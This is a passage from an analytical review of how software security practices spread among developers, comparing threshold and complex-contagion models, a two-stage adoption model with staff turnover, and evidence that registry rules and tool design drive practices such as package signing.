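The experiment also measured whether people returned to the forum after registering. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one email did, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three. If the same applied to safety practices, developers who adopted a practice because several colleagues had would be less likely to abandon it. But Centola did not randomly assign the number of emails. People who received more emails probably joined later, when earlier members had added more ratings and the forum was more worth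 revisiting.

Registering for a forum takes minutes and nobody disapproves of it. Centola expected social reinforcement to matter more for difficult behaviours, such as dieting or exercise. By that reasoning, it should also matter more for threat modelling. The experiment did not test whether reinforcement matters more for difficult behaviours. Its participants also could not talk to their buddies, while colleagues can talk to each other.

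### When one contact is sometimes enough

Because each network began with a single adopter, the first person to follow must have registered after just one email. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) argue in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* that adopting after contact with one adopter is normal, and that it reverses the conclusion about long ties. They point out that even studies that support complex contagion find that people with only one adopting contact have a substantial chance of adopting.

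In their main model, people always adopt once two contacts have, and adopt with a small probability q in each round if only one has. On a ring with many random long ties, occasional adoptions after only one contact has adopted let the practice spread slowly from neighbour to neighbour. Eventually the block of adopters grows so large that two of its long ties happen to reach the same distant person, who adopts and starts a new block.

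Eckles and colleagues proved that in very large networks this is faster than spread on the original ring, provided that the probability q is large compared with 1/√n, where n is the number of people. For 10,000 people, 1/√n is 1%. If people need three adopters instead of two, q must be large compared with 1/∛n, which is nearly 5% for the same network. The required probability is higher in smaller networks, so the result is less likely to apply to a company with 100 developers than to a large open-source community.

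They also simulated contagions on hundreds of real social networks, including villages in China, Uganda and India and Facebook friendships at American colleges. In every set of networks, with q at 5%, replacing a tenth of the ties with random ones shortened the average time to reach 90% of people. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more ties at random worked better than adding 25% more between people who already had a contact in common. Long ties still helped when q was only 0.1%.

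Centola and Macy had already let people adopt below their thresholds, and found that random ties still slowed complex contagion. In their model, people reconsidered in every round and easily gave up the practice, so early adopters often stopped before anyone joined them. Eckles and colleagues instead assume that people rarely give up a practice after adopting it, and acknowledge that their different result depends on this assumption.

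The single tie between a1 and b1 shows how much this matters. Suppose that developers always adopt if they see two adopters, and have a 5% chance each month if they see one. On average, b1 starts scanning after 20 months. The other nine members of team B then each see one adopter, so there is a 37% chance each month that at least one of them joins b1, after which everybody else follows. The whole team adopts in about two years, whereas under the strict rule this tie had no effect. But if developers reapply the new rule every month, b1 usually stops scanning before a colleague joins, and the average time for the whole team to adopt rises to nearly eight years. With the three well-placed ties, the team adopts within three months if nobody gives up.

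Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, explain the disagreement as a conflict between reach and reinforcement. Random ties reach more new people, while clustered ties give the same people more reasons to adopt. In their model, the probability of adoption per exposure is higher once a person has met enough adopters. They varied the probabilities before and after that point, the number of contacts, and how long adopters kept influencing others.

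Random networks did at least as well in most cases. Even under the conditions that most favoured clustering, clustered networks reached at least 5% more of the population in only 22% of the combinations of the two probabilities. This happened only when reinforcement at least nearly doubled the chance of adoption, and Wan and colleagues report that studies of real behaviour rarely find an effect above double. However, the 22% is a share of the combinations they tried, and real practices could be concentrated in one part of that range.

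Their results are compatible with Centola's experiment. His participants had few contacts, and each adopter's influence was probably brief because it came from one email. Both conditions favour clustered networks, whereas longer influence favours random ones. In a random network where everyone has ten contacts, the model predicts that a practice can take off without any reinforcement if each exposure has more than an 11% chance of leading to adoption and adopters are influential for one period. If they are influential for five periods, the chance need only exceed 2.3%. A scanner that comments on every code change repeatedly exposes colleagues to a practice, so long ties may do more to spread that practice than one developers mention once at a meeting.

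*Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (October 2026) also treats a network's effect as inseparable from the rule people use to decide whether to adopt. It keeps the warning that long ties may hinder complex contagion when only a few independent routes connect two groups.

On this evidence, the claim that long ties block complex contagion is too strong for practices that developers sometimes try after seeing one colleague use them and then keep. Branch protection is a plausible example because it stays on until somebody changes the setting. The claim is more convincing for threat modelling, which takes new effort each time and is easy to drop. Which side is right depends largely on how often developers adopt a practice after one contact and how often they later give it up, and neither side measured those rates.

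### Firms that copy successful neighbours

*When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, September 2026) simulates 1,000 firms deciding whether to adopt a digital technology. Each firm looks only at the neighbours that are outperforming it, and adopts when a large enough share of them have adopted the technology. The average threshold in the main runs was 70%.

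Under this rule, the technology usually spread to most firms, with a median final adoption of 90% in the main comparison. When firms looked at all their neighbours instead, the median was 1.2%. In those runs each firm had only four neighbours, so one successful example could be enough to persuade it. When Almirall and colleagues required at least two successful examples, the technology never spread widely.

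They then gave firms more neighbours. The typical firm with 20 neighbours had about nine successful digital neighbours when it adopted, and the typical firm with 50 had about 25. Almirall and colleagues regard this as genuine complex contagion, but a firm with nine examples may not have needed all nine. In some of these runs the technology spread from an initial 0.1% of firms, so the first to copy it probably had only one example to follow. The rule allows this because, if a firm outperforms all its traditional neighbours, its only better-performing neighbour is the digital one, so every neighbour that outperforms it has adopted. When the rule required two successful examples and firms had 50 neighbours, the technology could still take off, but only if at least 0.5% of firms had it at the start.

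Almirall and colleagues did not fit their simulation to data from real firms, and they deliberately chose settings close to the point where adoption either takes off or fails. They also gave digital firms an average return ten times that of traditional ones. The technology never took off when the return was only 1.5 times as high, and rarely did when it was twice as high. A safety practice seldom makes a team visibly outperform its neighbours, so the simulation's results may not carry over to safety practices. Developers who copy only their most successful colleagues might learn to skip security reviews, if the teams that skip them release sooner and have been lucky so far.

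## The two-stage view: hearing of a practice, adopting it, and leaving the company

Adoption often takes more than one conversation. A developer hears about threat modelling from a colleague, does nothing, and a few months later is persuaded to try it by another conversation. Two-stage models describe this pattern. Unlike in complex contagion, both conversations can be with the same colleague.

Rogers described adoption as five stages, in which people learn about an innovation, assess it and adopt it. Katriel kept two stages and added staff turnover. Turnover matters in this model because when people leave after hearing of a practice but before adopting it, their replacements have to start from the beginning.

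### How the model works

The model divides the staff into three groups. Naive people have never heard of the practice, informed people have heard of it but do not use it, and adopters use it. Their shares of the staff are N, I and A, which add up to 1. Each adopter makes β effective contacts a year with randomly chosen colleagues. A naive person adopts at the first contact with probability p and otherwise becomes informed. An informed person adopts at the next contact. Everyone leaves at the same rate μ, and a naive newcomer replaces each person who leaves.

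These rules give one equation for each group:

N′ = μ − βNA − μN

I′ = (1 − p)βNA − βIA − μI

A′ = β(pN + I)A − μA

The first equation adds newcomers, who arrive at rate μ, and subtracts naive people who meet an adopter or leave the company. The second adds naive people who hear of the practice but aren't persuaded at once, and subtracts informed people who adopt it or leave. The third adds naive people who adopt at once and informed people who adopt at a later contact, and subtracts adopters who leave.

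For now, adopters keep up the practice until they leave, so the contact parameter δ is still β/μ.

### Why there can be two stable levels

Imagine a single adopter in a company where nobody else has heard of the practice. She makes δ effective contacts before she leaves, and a share p of them adopt immediately. The others become informed, but with so few adopters around, they will probably leave before meeting another one. The practice therefore grows from almost nothing only if pδ is above 1, or

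δ > 1/p.

A practice that is already in use can survive with fewer contacts, because many of the people its adopters meet are informed and need only one more conversation. When all three shares have stopped changing, the first two equations give

I = (1 − p)N(1 − N).

The chance that a contact produces a new adopter is pN + I, which then equals

N − (1 − p)N².

For adoption to hold steady, this chance must equal 1/δ, since each adopter has to recruit one replacement in the course of δ contacts.

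Take p = 0.1. When everyone is naive, a contact has a 10% chance of producing an adopter. As the practice spreads and more people are informed, the chance rises, reaching 28% when 56% of staff are still naive. After that it falls, because so many people have already adopted. If the required chance lies between 10% and 28%, the practice can therefore hold steady at two different levels of adoption. In general the peak is 1/(4(1 − p)), so an established practice can persist only if

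δ > 4(1 − p).

With p at 0.1, the practice can persist above δ = 3.6 but takes off unaided only above δ = 10. Between these thresholds the model is bistable, meaning that zero adoption and a much higher level are both stable. If p is one-half or more, the chance never rises above its starting value, so the gap between the thresholds disappears and the model behaves much like simple contagion. If nobody ever adopts at first contact, no amount of contact makes a practice take off from almost nothing, although it can persist once δ is above 4.

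Solving for adoption gives

A = ½[1 − 2/δ ± √(1 − 4(1 − p)/δ)].

The plus sign gives the stable high level of adoption. In the bistable range, the minus sign gives a tipping point, an unstable equilibrium from which adoption either rises or falls.

Katriel's example uses p = 0.1 and δ = 5. If 4% of people adopt at the start and the rest are naive, the practice dies out. If 5% do, adoption eventually settles at 56.5%.

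Critical mass in this model depends on how many people know about a practice as well as how many use it. The formula puts the tipping point at 3.5% of people using the practice, with another 11.5% already informed. A 4% start fails in Katriel's runs because nobody else is informed at the start. If 12% of staff were informed beforehand, a group of 4% would be enough.

The equations also imply that adoption falls at first in both of Katriel's runs. While nearly everyone is naive, only about one contact in ten produces an adopter, but one in five is needed to replace those who leave. The run that starts at 5% adoption still succeeds because enough people become informed before the adopters have left. If people stay at the company for 2.5 years on average, a numerical solution shows adoption falling from 5% to 3.8% over about five years and getting halfway to its plateau more than 30 years after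 the start. With a 10% start, it gets there in about nine years. Few managers would wait 30 years, so a pilot that only just exceeds the critical mass is not much use.

An earlier model shows how much the extra stage slows the start of adoption. In Krapivsky, Redner and Volovik's *Reinforcement-Driven Spread of Innovations and Fads* (2011), each contact with an adopter raises a person's awareness by one level, and the model allows any number of levels before the person adopts. Nobody leaves, so everyone eventually adopts. The time adoption takes to take off grows with the logarithm of the population when one contact is enough, and with the square root when two are needed. For a company of 100 with a single adopter who makes two effective contacts a year, their formulas give a little over two years if one contact is enough and about 11 if two are needed. If people stay four years on average,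 most of the original staff will have left before those 11 years are up.

### How long people stay

The effect of turnover is easiest to see when the contact rate is fixed and the average stay varies. Suppose p is 0.1 and each adopter makes two effective contacts a year, so δ is twice the average stay in years. These values are illustrative and were not measured at any company. The table gives the level at which an established practice settles, the tipping point, and the level under simple contagion with the same number of contacts.

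| Average stay | δ | Established practice settles at | Tipping point | Simple contagion settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 | 80% | 0% | 90% |
| 4 years | 8 | 75% | 0.4% | 88% |
| 3 years | 6 | 65% | 1.7% | 83% |
| 2.5 years | 5 | 56% | 3.5% | 80% |
| 2 years | 4 | 41% | 9% | 75% |
| 1.8 years | 3.6 | 22% | 22% | 72% |
| 1.5 years | 3 | 0% | none | 67% |

If employees' average stay at a company shortened from four years to 2.5, adoption would fall from 75% to 56%, which might look like an ordinary decline in discipline. Below 1.8 years, adoption would collapse. Under simple contagion, the practice would survive until the average stay fell to six months.

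Lengthening the average stay to 2.5 years does not reverse the collapse. Adoption can hold steady at 56% with stays of that length, but it remains at zero once nobody uses the practice or remembers hearing about it. The practice recovers unaided from almost nothing only when the average stay exceeds five years, and adoption then climbs to 80%. This is hysteresis, since an established practice needs an average stay of only 1.8 years to survive.

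Restarting a practice is easier than the five-year figure suggests. At an average stay of four years, about 0.5% of staff, or one enthusiast in a company of 200, is enough to restart it even if nobody else has heard of it. At three years it takes a little over 2%, or four or five people. Restarting is therefore seriously difficult only at the shorter stays in the table. Luck also matters in small companies, because one enthusiast may resign after a month. The equations don't capture this because they treat staff as a continuous quantity.

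More contact can compensate for shorter stays because the final level depends only on δ. A company with an average stay of 1.5 years could sustain an established practice if each adopter made 2.5 effective contacts a year instead of two. This calculation assumes that turnover doesn't change the contact rate, an assumption examined later using the measured effects of turnover.

### When people give the practice up

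In Katriel's version with abandonment, adopters drop the practice for good at a rate γ. The loss term in the third equation becomes (γ + μ)A, and the contact parameter becomes

δ = β/(γ + μ).

The practice can still persist only when δ is above 4(1 − p), and it still spreads from almost no users when δ is above 1/p. The share of people using it at any time is multiplied by μ/(γ + μ). If staff stay four years and use the practice for one year on average, with p = 0.1 and δ = 5, about 11% of them would be using it and another 45% would have given it up.

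When people drop a practice much faster than they leave the company, that steady level can become unstable. A surge of adoption leaves few people still to be persuaded. The adopters then lose interest, and because former users never resume the practice, it nearly disappears until turnover brings in enough newcomers for another surge. This produces repeated waves of adoption even though each person adopts at most once.

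Katriel simulated this with p = 0.15, an average stay of 20 years and an average of one year using the practice. At δ = 8, adoption cycled between less than 0.2% and nearly 25% of people about every 29 years. Reducing δ to 7 lengthened the cycle to about 128 years. At δ = 5, the practice could not take off from almost no adopters, but a small group of adopters could still set off one large surge, after which the practice died out for good. A new testing method that half the company tries and nobody uses three years later could fit this pattern.

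Repeated waves seem much less likely for safety practices. At p = 0.1, Katriel's stability condition implies that for waves to recur, people must drop the practice roughly 22 times as fast as they leave the company. If they stay four years on average, they would keep up the practice for little more than two months, and each adopter would also have to make more than one effective contact a week. A single surge is less demanding. At δ = 5, people would have to drop the practice about nine times as fast as they leave, or after about five months with the same average stay.

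### Whether the waves survive more realistic conditions

Two papers from November 2026 examined how robust these waves are. *Oscillations in two-stage contagion on networks* added spontaneous adoption, in which a naive person takes up the behaviour without meeting an adopter, as when a developer tries a tool after reading about it. In the main example, the regular waves disappeared once roughly one naive person in 750 adopted spontaneously in the average time an adopter kept up the behaviour. Even with the settings that best preserved the waves, about one in 85 was enough to end them. Spontaneous adopters keep adoption from falling very low between surges, so fewer potential adopters build up for the next one.

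In finite populations, only irregular fluctuations driven by chance remained. The use of a practice at a company might therefore rise and fall without any regular cycle. The sustained waves also required a first-contact adoption probability below about 0.17 and slow turnover, with people staying at least 18 times as long as they kept up the behaviour.

*Oscillations in two-stage contagion on networks* also tested the assumption of random mixing. On a sparse network, adopters soon have few naive people left around them. When people had ten contacts on average, a naive person saw only about a quarter as many adopters as random mixing would imply. Informed people saw more than random mixing would imply, because they had usually learned about the behaviour from somebody nearby.

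The waves died down unless each person had several hundred contacts in the main example, or about 70 when first-contact adoption was rarer. Three-quarters of those contacts were inactive at any moment, so far fewer could pass on the behaviour. Simulations with up to 320,000 people confirmed that the waves need a minimum number of contacts. Bistability still occurred on sparse networks, but over a narrower range of turnover rates, shifted towards faster turnover. The exact thresholds in the length-of-stay example would therefore be wrong for a company where most people talk only to their own team.

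The other paper, *Round-Based Contagion Generates Chaos from Oscillatory Dynamics* (Muñoz, Nuño and Meacci, 2026), changes the model's timing so that each person can change state at most once per round and new adopters influence others only from the next round. Many companies similarly review their ways of working at fixed intervals, such as quarterly planning meetings. The regular waves remain if rounds are short, but they can become chaotic if a round lasts at least about twice as long as people keep up the behaviour. In one example, two simulations whose starting points differed by one part in 100 million stayed close for about six surges, then diverged completely.

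The chaos appeared only under narrow conditions. In the main example, p had to lie between about 2.3% and 5.6%, and no more than about 4% of people could be replaced in each round. If rounds were quarterly, staff would have to abandon a practice after six weeks or less on average but stay at the company for more than six years. Muñoz and colleagues found no chaos when adoption was permanent. Between surges in their main chaotic example, adoption fell below one person in a million, so nobody in a real company would still be using the practice.

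These results weaken the case for endless cycles much more than the case for two stable levels. A safety practice that people keep for years does not meet the conditions for waves anyway, but it may still have two stable levels.

### Other ways to stay naive

Processes other than turnover can also maintain a supply of naive people. *When ideas go viral* (Heidecke and Barbarossa, 2020) models a population that nobody leaves, but in which informed people forget what they heard and former adopters eventually become open to the idea again. The model still produces bistability, hysteresis and waves, and Heidecke and Barbarossa conjecture that two-stage contagion will do so with any source of new naive people.

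With forgetting included, however, two positive levels of adoption (one of them a tipping point) were possible in their main numerical example only if fewer than about 20% of people adopted at first contact, compared with 50% in Katriel's model. They chose the parameter values to show the model's range of behaviour and did not base them on data. For a software company, their result suggests that low turnover alone may not protect a practice, because staff who stay for ten years can still forget the training they had in their first month.

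The outcome also depends on how people move between stages. *Mathematical models of innovation diffusion with stage structure* (2006), which has separate awareness and decision stages, found a single threshold for success when adoption through contacts rose in proportion to the number of adopters. It found two stable levels of adoption (bistability) only when adoption rose more than proportionally. Katriel points out that the model also included people who learn about or adopt an innovation through the mass media, and that some of its results assumed this influence was strong. He expects strong outside influence to mute or cancel effects such as bistability.

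*A stochastic two-stage innovation diffusion model on a lattice* (Coletti, de Oliveira and Rodriguez, 2016) allows informed people to pass on news of an innovation before adopting it. In Katriel's model, only adopters can do this. The difference matters for software, because developers often discuss tools they have never used. If that talk makes colleagues easier to persuade, a model that counts only contacts with adopters will overestimate how hard it is to start a practice.

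### When some newcomers already use the practice

Katriel's assumption that every newcomer is naive is the hardest to accept for software companies. Developers change jobs and bring their habits with them. The model can include this by letting a share h of joiners arrive as adopters, with the rest still naive. The first and third equations become

N′ = μ(1 − h) − βNA − μN

A′ = μh + β(pN + I)A − μA.

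Adoption can no longer stay at zero, because some new employees arrive each year already trained to use the practice. It can still settle at a low level if most of them leave without converting enough colleagues to raise it further.

With p = 0.1 and δ = 5, the low level rises from zero to about 1.6% of staff as h increases, and it disappears when h reaches about 0.4%. Training one joiner in 270 therefore leaves only one stable level, about 57% of staff, whatever level the company starts from. Other plausible values give similar results. At δ = 4, which corresponds to two-year stays in the earlier example, the low level disappears when about 0.9% of joiners are trained. If δ is 5 and nobody ever adopts at first contact, it disappears at 1.3%.

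Joiners may be able to destabilize zero adoption even if none of them is already an adopter. Suppose some heard of the practice at a previous job and would adopt it after one more contact. With p = 0.1 and δ = 5, zero adoption becomes unstable once more than one in nine joiners is informed in this way. Most experienced developers have already used or seen code review, so the model gives little reason to expect a stable low level of it in a company that hires them. The model may better explain why an unfamiliar practice fails, such as a method invented at one company and rarely used elsewhere.

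However, the low level can take a very long time to disappear. With 2.5-year stays and no adopters at the start, a company where 1% of joiners are trained takes almost 30 years to reach 28% adoption, half the usual plateau. If 5% of joiners are trained, it takes about nine years. Two companies could therefore have very different adoption rates for a decade or more even though both would eventually reach the same level. Researchers comparing surveys taken a few years apart could easily mistake such slow change for bistability.

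Hiring people who already use a practice can thus have an effect out of proportion to their number. A company that hired 40 people a year, two of them trained, would be at the 5% rate. But the calculation assumes that these two keep using the practice among colleagues who do not, and that they are as likely to be heard as any other adopter.

### Fitting the model to data

Katriel acknowledges that a model's ability to produce a familiar pattern does not prove that its mechanism is the real cause, and he calls for fitting two-stage models to data. Neither of the November 2026 papers fits such a model to data.

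Related models have been easier to compare with historical data. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, studied how physicists took up Feynman diagrams, a way of organising difficult calculations with drawings. They went through the main physics journals page by page and counted the authors who used the diagrams, from 1949 to 1954 in the United States and Japan and from 1952 to 1959 in the Soviet Union. They then fitted several models adapted from epidemiology that allowed for newcomers and departures. Some of the models also had an intermediate stage for people who had been exposed to the idea but did not yet use it.

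The case resembles a demanding safety practice in that physicists needed time to learn the diagrams and, in the early years, almost always learned them through personal contact. Bettencourt and colleagues had letters, lecture notes and interviews that helped establish who had learned from whom. But the number of users was still rising in all three countries when the records ended, so the data could not show whether adoption had one stable level or two. Physics was also growing rapidly, while Katriel's model assumes a constant number of people.

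A comparable test in a software company would need to record both when developers first heard of a practice and when they started using it. Version-control logs can show when developers started using some practices, but rarely when they first heard of them. Without the date of first hearing, researchers can't distinguish a developer who adopted a practice on first contact from one who had heard about it three years earlier, and they have to guess p, which determines whether the model has two stable levels.

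## The organisational view: rules, defaults and tool design decide

On the organisational view, companies and software platforms influence developers' safety practices more than colleagues do. Companies and platforms decide what developers must do, what happens if they do nothing, and how much trouble each step takes, and most developers go along with it. For example, if a company's systems reject unscanned code, developers will scan it without being persuaded by colleagues. In the threshold, complex-contagion and two-stage models, by contrast, colleagues persuade a developer to adopt a practice or lead her to delay.

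Schelling's hockey player made the same point when he said that everyone would wear a helmet if the league required it. The league began requiring helmets in 1979, but only for new players, and the last player without one retired in 1997.

This view also explains why developers often neglect safety practices they know they should follow. *The Case for Adaptive Security Interventions* (2020), a review of research on secure coding, cites studies in which students and professional developers neglected security unless they were told to attend to it. Other developers agreed that security tools were important but didn't use them. Security is rarely a developer's immediate task, so supporters of this view would change the task rather than try to change developers.

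### Signing follows the registry's rules

The most striking figures come from software signing. Maintainers sign a package by attaching a cryptographic signature, which lets users check who published it and whether anyone has altered it since. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, compared registries with different policies. Maven Central, for Java packages, has required signatures since 2005. PyPI, for Python, played down signatures from March 2018 and stopped supporting them in May 2023. Docker Hub, which hosts container images that bundle a program with everything it needs to run, offers an optional signing tool. Hugging Face, for AI models, has no stated policy. The table gives the figures for 2023.

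| Registry | Policy | Signed | Valid, among those signed | Validly signed, of everything published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% | 71% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with its own tool | 1.0% | 100% | 1% |
| PyPI | Discouraged, then withdrawn | 0.2% | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | None | 0.1% | 23.9% | 0.01% |

The registries also differ in other ways. On Hugging Face, for example, people sign individual changes to a model rather than finished packages. Maven's rule also predates the data, so there is no earlier period to compare. But it is hard to think of another difference between Java and Python programmers that would produce 97% on one registry and less than 1% on the other.

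The evidence from changes in policy is weaker. Signing on PyPI fell after March 2018, when the registry removed the parts of its website that encouraged it, but it was already declining. Signing on Docker Hub rose after a 2019 update that showed users more about each image. But the same statistical test found a significant change on Docker Hub after PyPI's decision, which is unlikely to have caused it. The increase on Docker Hub also didn't last, and the signing rate there in 2023 was below its nine-year average of 2.5%.

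News of security breaches seems to have had little effect. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software, but Schorlemmer and colleagues found no discernible effect on signing at any of the registries. A 2019 break-in at Docker Hub itself, after which more than 100,000 users had to secure their accounts, had no discernible effect either. Maven's signing rate had almost no room to rise and PyPI was discouraging signatures, so this was a weak test of whether alarm changes behaviour.

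They also conclude that the first signature is the hardest. Outside Maven, a file was about 40 times as likely as average to be signed if an earlier file from the same package was. People may keep signing once they have learned how, but the figure would be the same without any learning if 2.5% of packages always signed their files and the rest never did.

### Taking the work out of a practice

In the organisational view, tool design matters as well as rules. In 2023, problems with public keys accounted for more than 99% of the invalid signatures on Maven and PyPI. For example, maintainers had let keys expire or had not published them where users could find them. A newer system avoids most of these problems by issuing a short-lived certificate to the automated process that builds a release, so the maintainer has no key to manage. npm introduced records signed this way in 2023 and PyPI in 2024,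 according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026).

Neither registry made them compulsory, yet by September 2026 they were common among active packages. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found them on at least one release of 43% of sampled npm packages and 40% of sampled PyPI packages. The samples covered packages with at least four releases since April 2024, and one over-represented frequent publishers, who often automate their releases. The percentages are therefore not comparable with PyPI's 0.2% in 2023, which was a share of files, but they suggest that an optional practice can spread quickly once tools automate most of the steps.

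Maven allows a comparison within one community because it requires one kind of signature and leaves a newer kind optional. Among the sampled packages, 99% had the required signature, but only 0.1% of releases had the newer one. This contrast exaggerates the effect of the rule, since a maintainer who has already signed a release the old way has little reason to sign it again.

The npm figures also show a limit to the organisational view. About 51% of popular packages carried the new records, compared with 26% of randomly chosen ones, although the same registry rules applied to all of them. Popular projects may have more staff, more demanding users, or more contact with other projects that sign, but the registry's rules don't show which of these explains the gap.

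Projects that started publishing such a record with their releases usually continued. Of 188 npm and PyPI packages that had ever carried one on a stable release, 19 later published a stable release without one. An automated build repeats its configured steps each time it runs, so continuing takes almost no effort.

Tool design also mattered for static analysis, which looks for bugs in code without running it. Facebook's engineers first ran their analyser, Infer, overnight and assigned its warnings to suitable developers, who fixed almost none of them. They then had Infer post its warnings as comments on each code change during review, and developers fixed most of them, even though the analysis was the same. Google's engineers also moved warnings into code review after developers had largely ignored a separate dashboard.

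A warning that arrives during review concerns code the developer still has in mind, so she can fix it before starting anything else. The reviewer also sees the warning and may ask why she hasn't fixed it. Part of the improvement could therefore come from peer pressure that the new design made possible.

### The company adopts, then its staff may not

Developers rarely buy their own security tools. Usually the company adopts a tool first, and its staff then decide whether to use it. Among the accounts of this process that Swanson describes in *How Is an IT Innovation Assimilated*, Gallivan (2001) calls the staff's use "secondary" and attributes the company's progress largely to it. The later steps include adapting the technology, accepting it, making it routine and finally building it into the company's wider systems.

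This differs from Katriel's two stages, in which one person first hears of a practice from an adopter and later takes it up. Here two different parties decide, and the first may never use the practice itself. If 80% of companies require threat modelling and 30% of the teams in those companies do it, a survey of companies will show 80% adoption, although only 24% of teams are doing it (assuming that companies have similar numbers of teams and that nobody does it elsewhere).

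Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, called a related discrepancy the assimilation gap. They plotted how many companies had acquired a technology by each date and how many had deployed it, and measured the gap as the difference between the two curves.

Suppose ten companies a year buy a scanner and each takes three years to deploy it. After ten years, 100 companies own it and 70 use it. If half of the buyers never deploy it, only 35 use it. The sales figures are the same in both cases, so a researcher who fitted a contagion model to them would get the same answer.

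Fichman and Kemerer compared the gap between buying and using three technologies for building software. The gap was very pronounced for computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, which automate parts of design and programming. It was more moderate, though still statistically significant, for relational databases and for fourth-generation languages, which let programmers write business software with fewer instructions. They warned that strong sales can make a technology look certain to succeed even when few buyers are using it. Rossi, Russo and Succi later studied the same kind of gap for the office software OpenOffice in *Path dependent stochastic models to detect planned and actual technology use* (2011).

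Two features can make a large gap more likely. One is a knowledge barrier, meaning that the technology is hard to learn. *The Assimilation of Software Process Innovations* (Fichman and Kemerer, 1997) examined this barrier in a study of 608 IT organisations and object-oriented programming languages. It placed each organisation at one of six stages, from first awareness through trial and commitment to general deployment. Threat modelling has a knowledge barrier because a team has to learn to think like an attacker before the exercise is much use.

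The other feature is increasing returns, which means that a technology becomes more useful as more people use it. Centola and Macy also gave this as a reason for complex contagion. A company may therefore buy a system for signing commits and find that no developer bothers to be the first to use it. The purchase completes the first stage, but the staff still face the problem that threshold models describe.

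### Why a company makes a rule in the first place

A rule can spread a practice only after somebody decides to make the rule. In the classic study of such decisions, published in 1983, the sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker examined when 167 American cities adopted civil service reform between 1880 and 1935. The reform replaced political appointments with formal hiring procedures. Some states required it and others left the choice to their cities, so Tolbert and Zucker could compare adoption with and without a mandate.

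Cities adopted civil service reform quickly where the state required it. Elsewhere it spread gradually, and the reasons for adopting it seemed to change. Before about 1915, a city's characteristics helped predict whether it adopted the reform, which suggests that adopters had particular problems to solve. Later those characteristics no longer predicted adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that by then the reform had become something a respectable city was expected to have.

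They inferred legitimacy from this loss of predictive power and did not measure it directly. The cities with the greatest need may have adopted first, leaving cities too similar for the statistics to distinguish. If legitimacy did drive the later adopters, it presumably came from the earlier ones, which is contagion between organisations. So the results from states with mandates support the organisational view, while the study's other results fit a threshold model at least as well.

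A law can also spread practices that it doesn't specifically require. Edelman, in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, studied personnel practices in 52 American organisations. The civil rights mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary management look illegitimate, and formal grievance procedures for non-union employees then spread. Data-protection law could plausibly spread security reviews in the same way, as companies look for something to show a regulator.

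If safety practices follow this pattern, the first companies to require security scanning will be those that have had a breach or hold sensitive data. Later ones will require it because customers and auditors expect it, so they will have less reason to care whether the scans find anything. The number of companies with a scanning rule could therefore keep rising while the average rule becomes less effective.

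### What practitioners say

Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (*DASP*, 2022) interviewed 19 engineers and nine security specialists from 25 companies in 2021 and grouped their answers into 33 "drivers" of security practices. The table lists some of these drivers and how many of the 28 interviewees raised each one.

| Driver | People who raised it |
|---|---|
| Whether others in the company or profession have adopted | 28 |
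| The organisation promoting or requiring security | 27 |
| Less effort to learn or apply it | 27 |
| Knowing the benefits | 24 |
| How developers see restrictions imposed for security | 19 |
| Having somebody in a security role | 18 |
| Tools that fit into the workflow | 11 |
| Overcoming resistance to change | 6 |

Most of these are things a company controls, as the organisational view predicts. A chief technology officer thought senior executives' backing was probably the most important of all. One developer described a company where security was so well embedded in the process that he only needed to know which requirements to meet and whom to contact. The complaints were mostly organisational too. Developers spoke of managers who put delivery first, and one was annoyed that the legal and privacy departments were slow to assess his team's system.

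But colleagues came up in every interview. An engineer at a video-game company came close to a textbook description of a threshold, saying that "if nobody else takes it seriously, I'll never take it seriously", and that people will do the bare minimum if only one person keeps talking about security.

The counts don't show which driver is stronger. Larios-Vargas and colleagues based their questions on a psychological model that includes social influence, and asked people how far their own habits affected others, so it is not surprising that everybody mentioned social influence. People may also misjudge their own motives. An engineer who scans her code because the build would otherwise fail may sincerely believe she does it because of the team's culture.

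### Compliance without use

A rule leads developers to do what the organisation checks for. Maven checks that files have signatures, and they do, but more than a quarter of the 2023 signatures failed verification when Schorlemmer and colleagues tested them. Some had been valid when made and failed only because the key had since expired, while others had never been valid. Among Maven files whose keys had expired by the time of the test, maintainers had signed 16.8% after the expiry date. On Docker Hub, the signing tool made every signature valid, but hardly anyone used it. Requirements seem to increase how many files are signed, while well-designed tools seem to make the signatures valid.

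In Russo's survey of more than 100 organisations, over 85% adapted their official software development method from one project to the next, and more than half did not think it important to use the method on every project. Some of this is sensible, because a small internal tool doesn't need the same process as a payment system. But it means an outsider can learn little about what a given team does from a written rule.

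Audits and training can fail in the same way. *The Case for Adaptive Security Interventions* describes a long-term study of a company that gave its developers a security audit and workshops. Managers regarded security as an implicit part of the job, but daily tasks took up most of the developers' attention, and they had no time to work on security in detail.

These cases are evidence against the claim that an organisation's decision is enough. They are weaker evidence against the claim that organisations matter most, because a supporter can reply that the company should have changed the workflow instead of holding a workshop. A rule that blocks a release is much harder to ignore, but some practices are difficult to enforce this way. A system can check that a threat model exists, but not that anybody thought hard about it. The same problem arises with AI developers' company-wide safety rules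 whenever they call for judgement. Some companies won't enforce a rule if it costs too much. One security specialist told Larios-Vargas and colleagues that certain businesses might accept contract penalties rather than do the work.

### How rules enter the contagion models

The contagion models can accommodate most of this. Rossman (2009), in *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy*, models people who judge an innovation by how well it fits institutions, meaning shared ideas of what is proper. A practice that already fits those ideas should need fewer existing adopters before others take it up, and a company rule can provide some of that fit before the practice starts to spread.

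In a threshold model, a rule or a better tool makes adoption more attractive relative to the status quo. If skipping the practice now costs c in delays or awkward questions, the formula of Tanase and colleagues (resistance R over the weight γ given to others' choices) becomes

threshold = (R − c)/γ.

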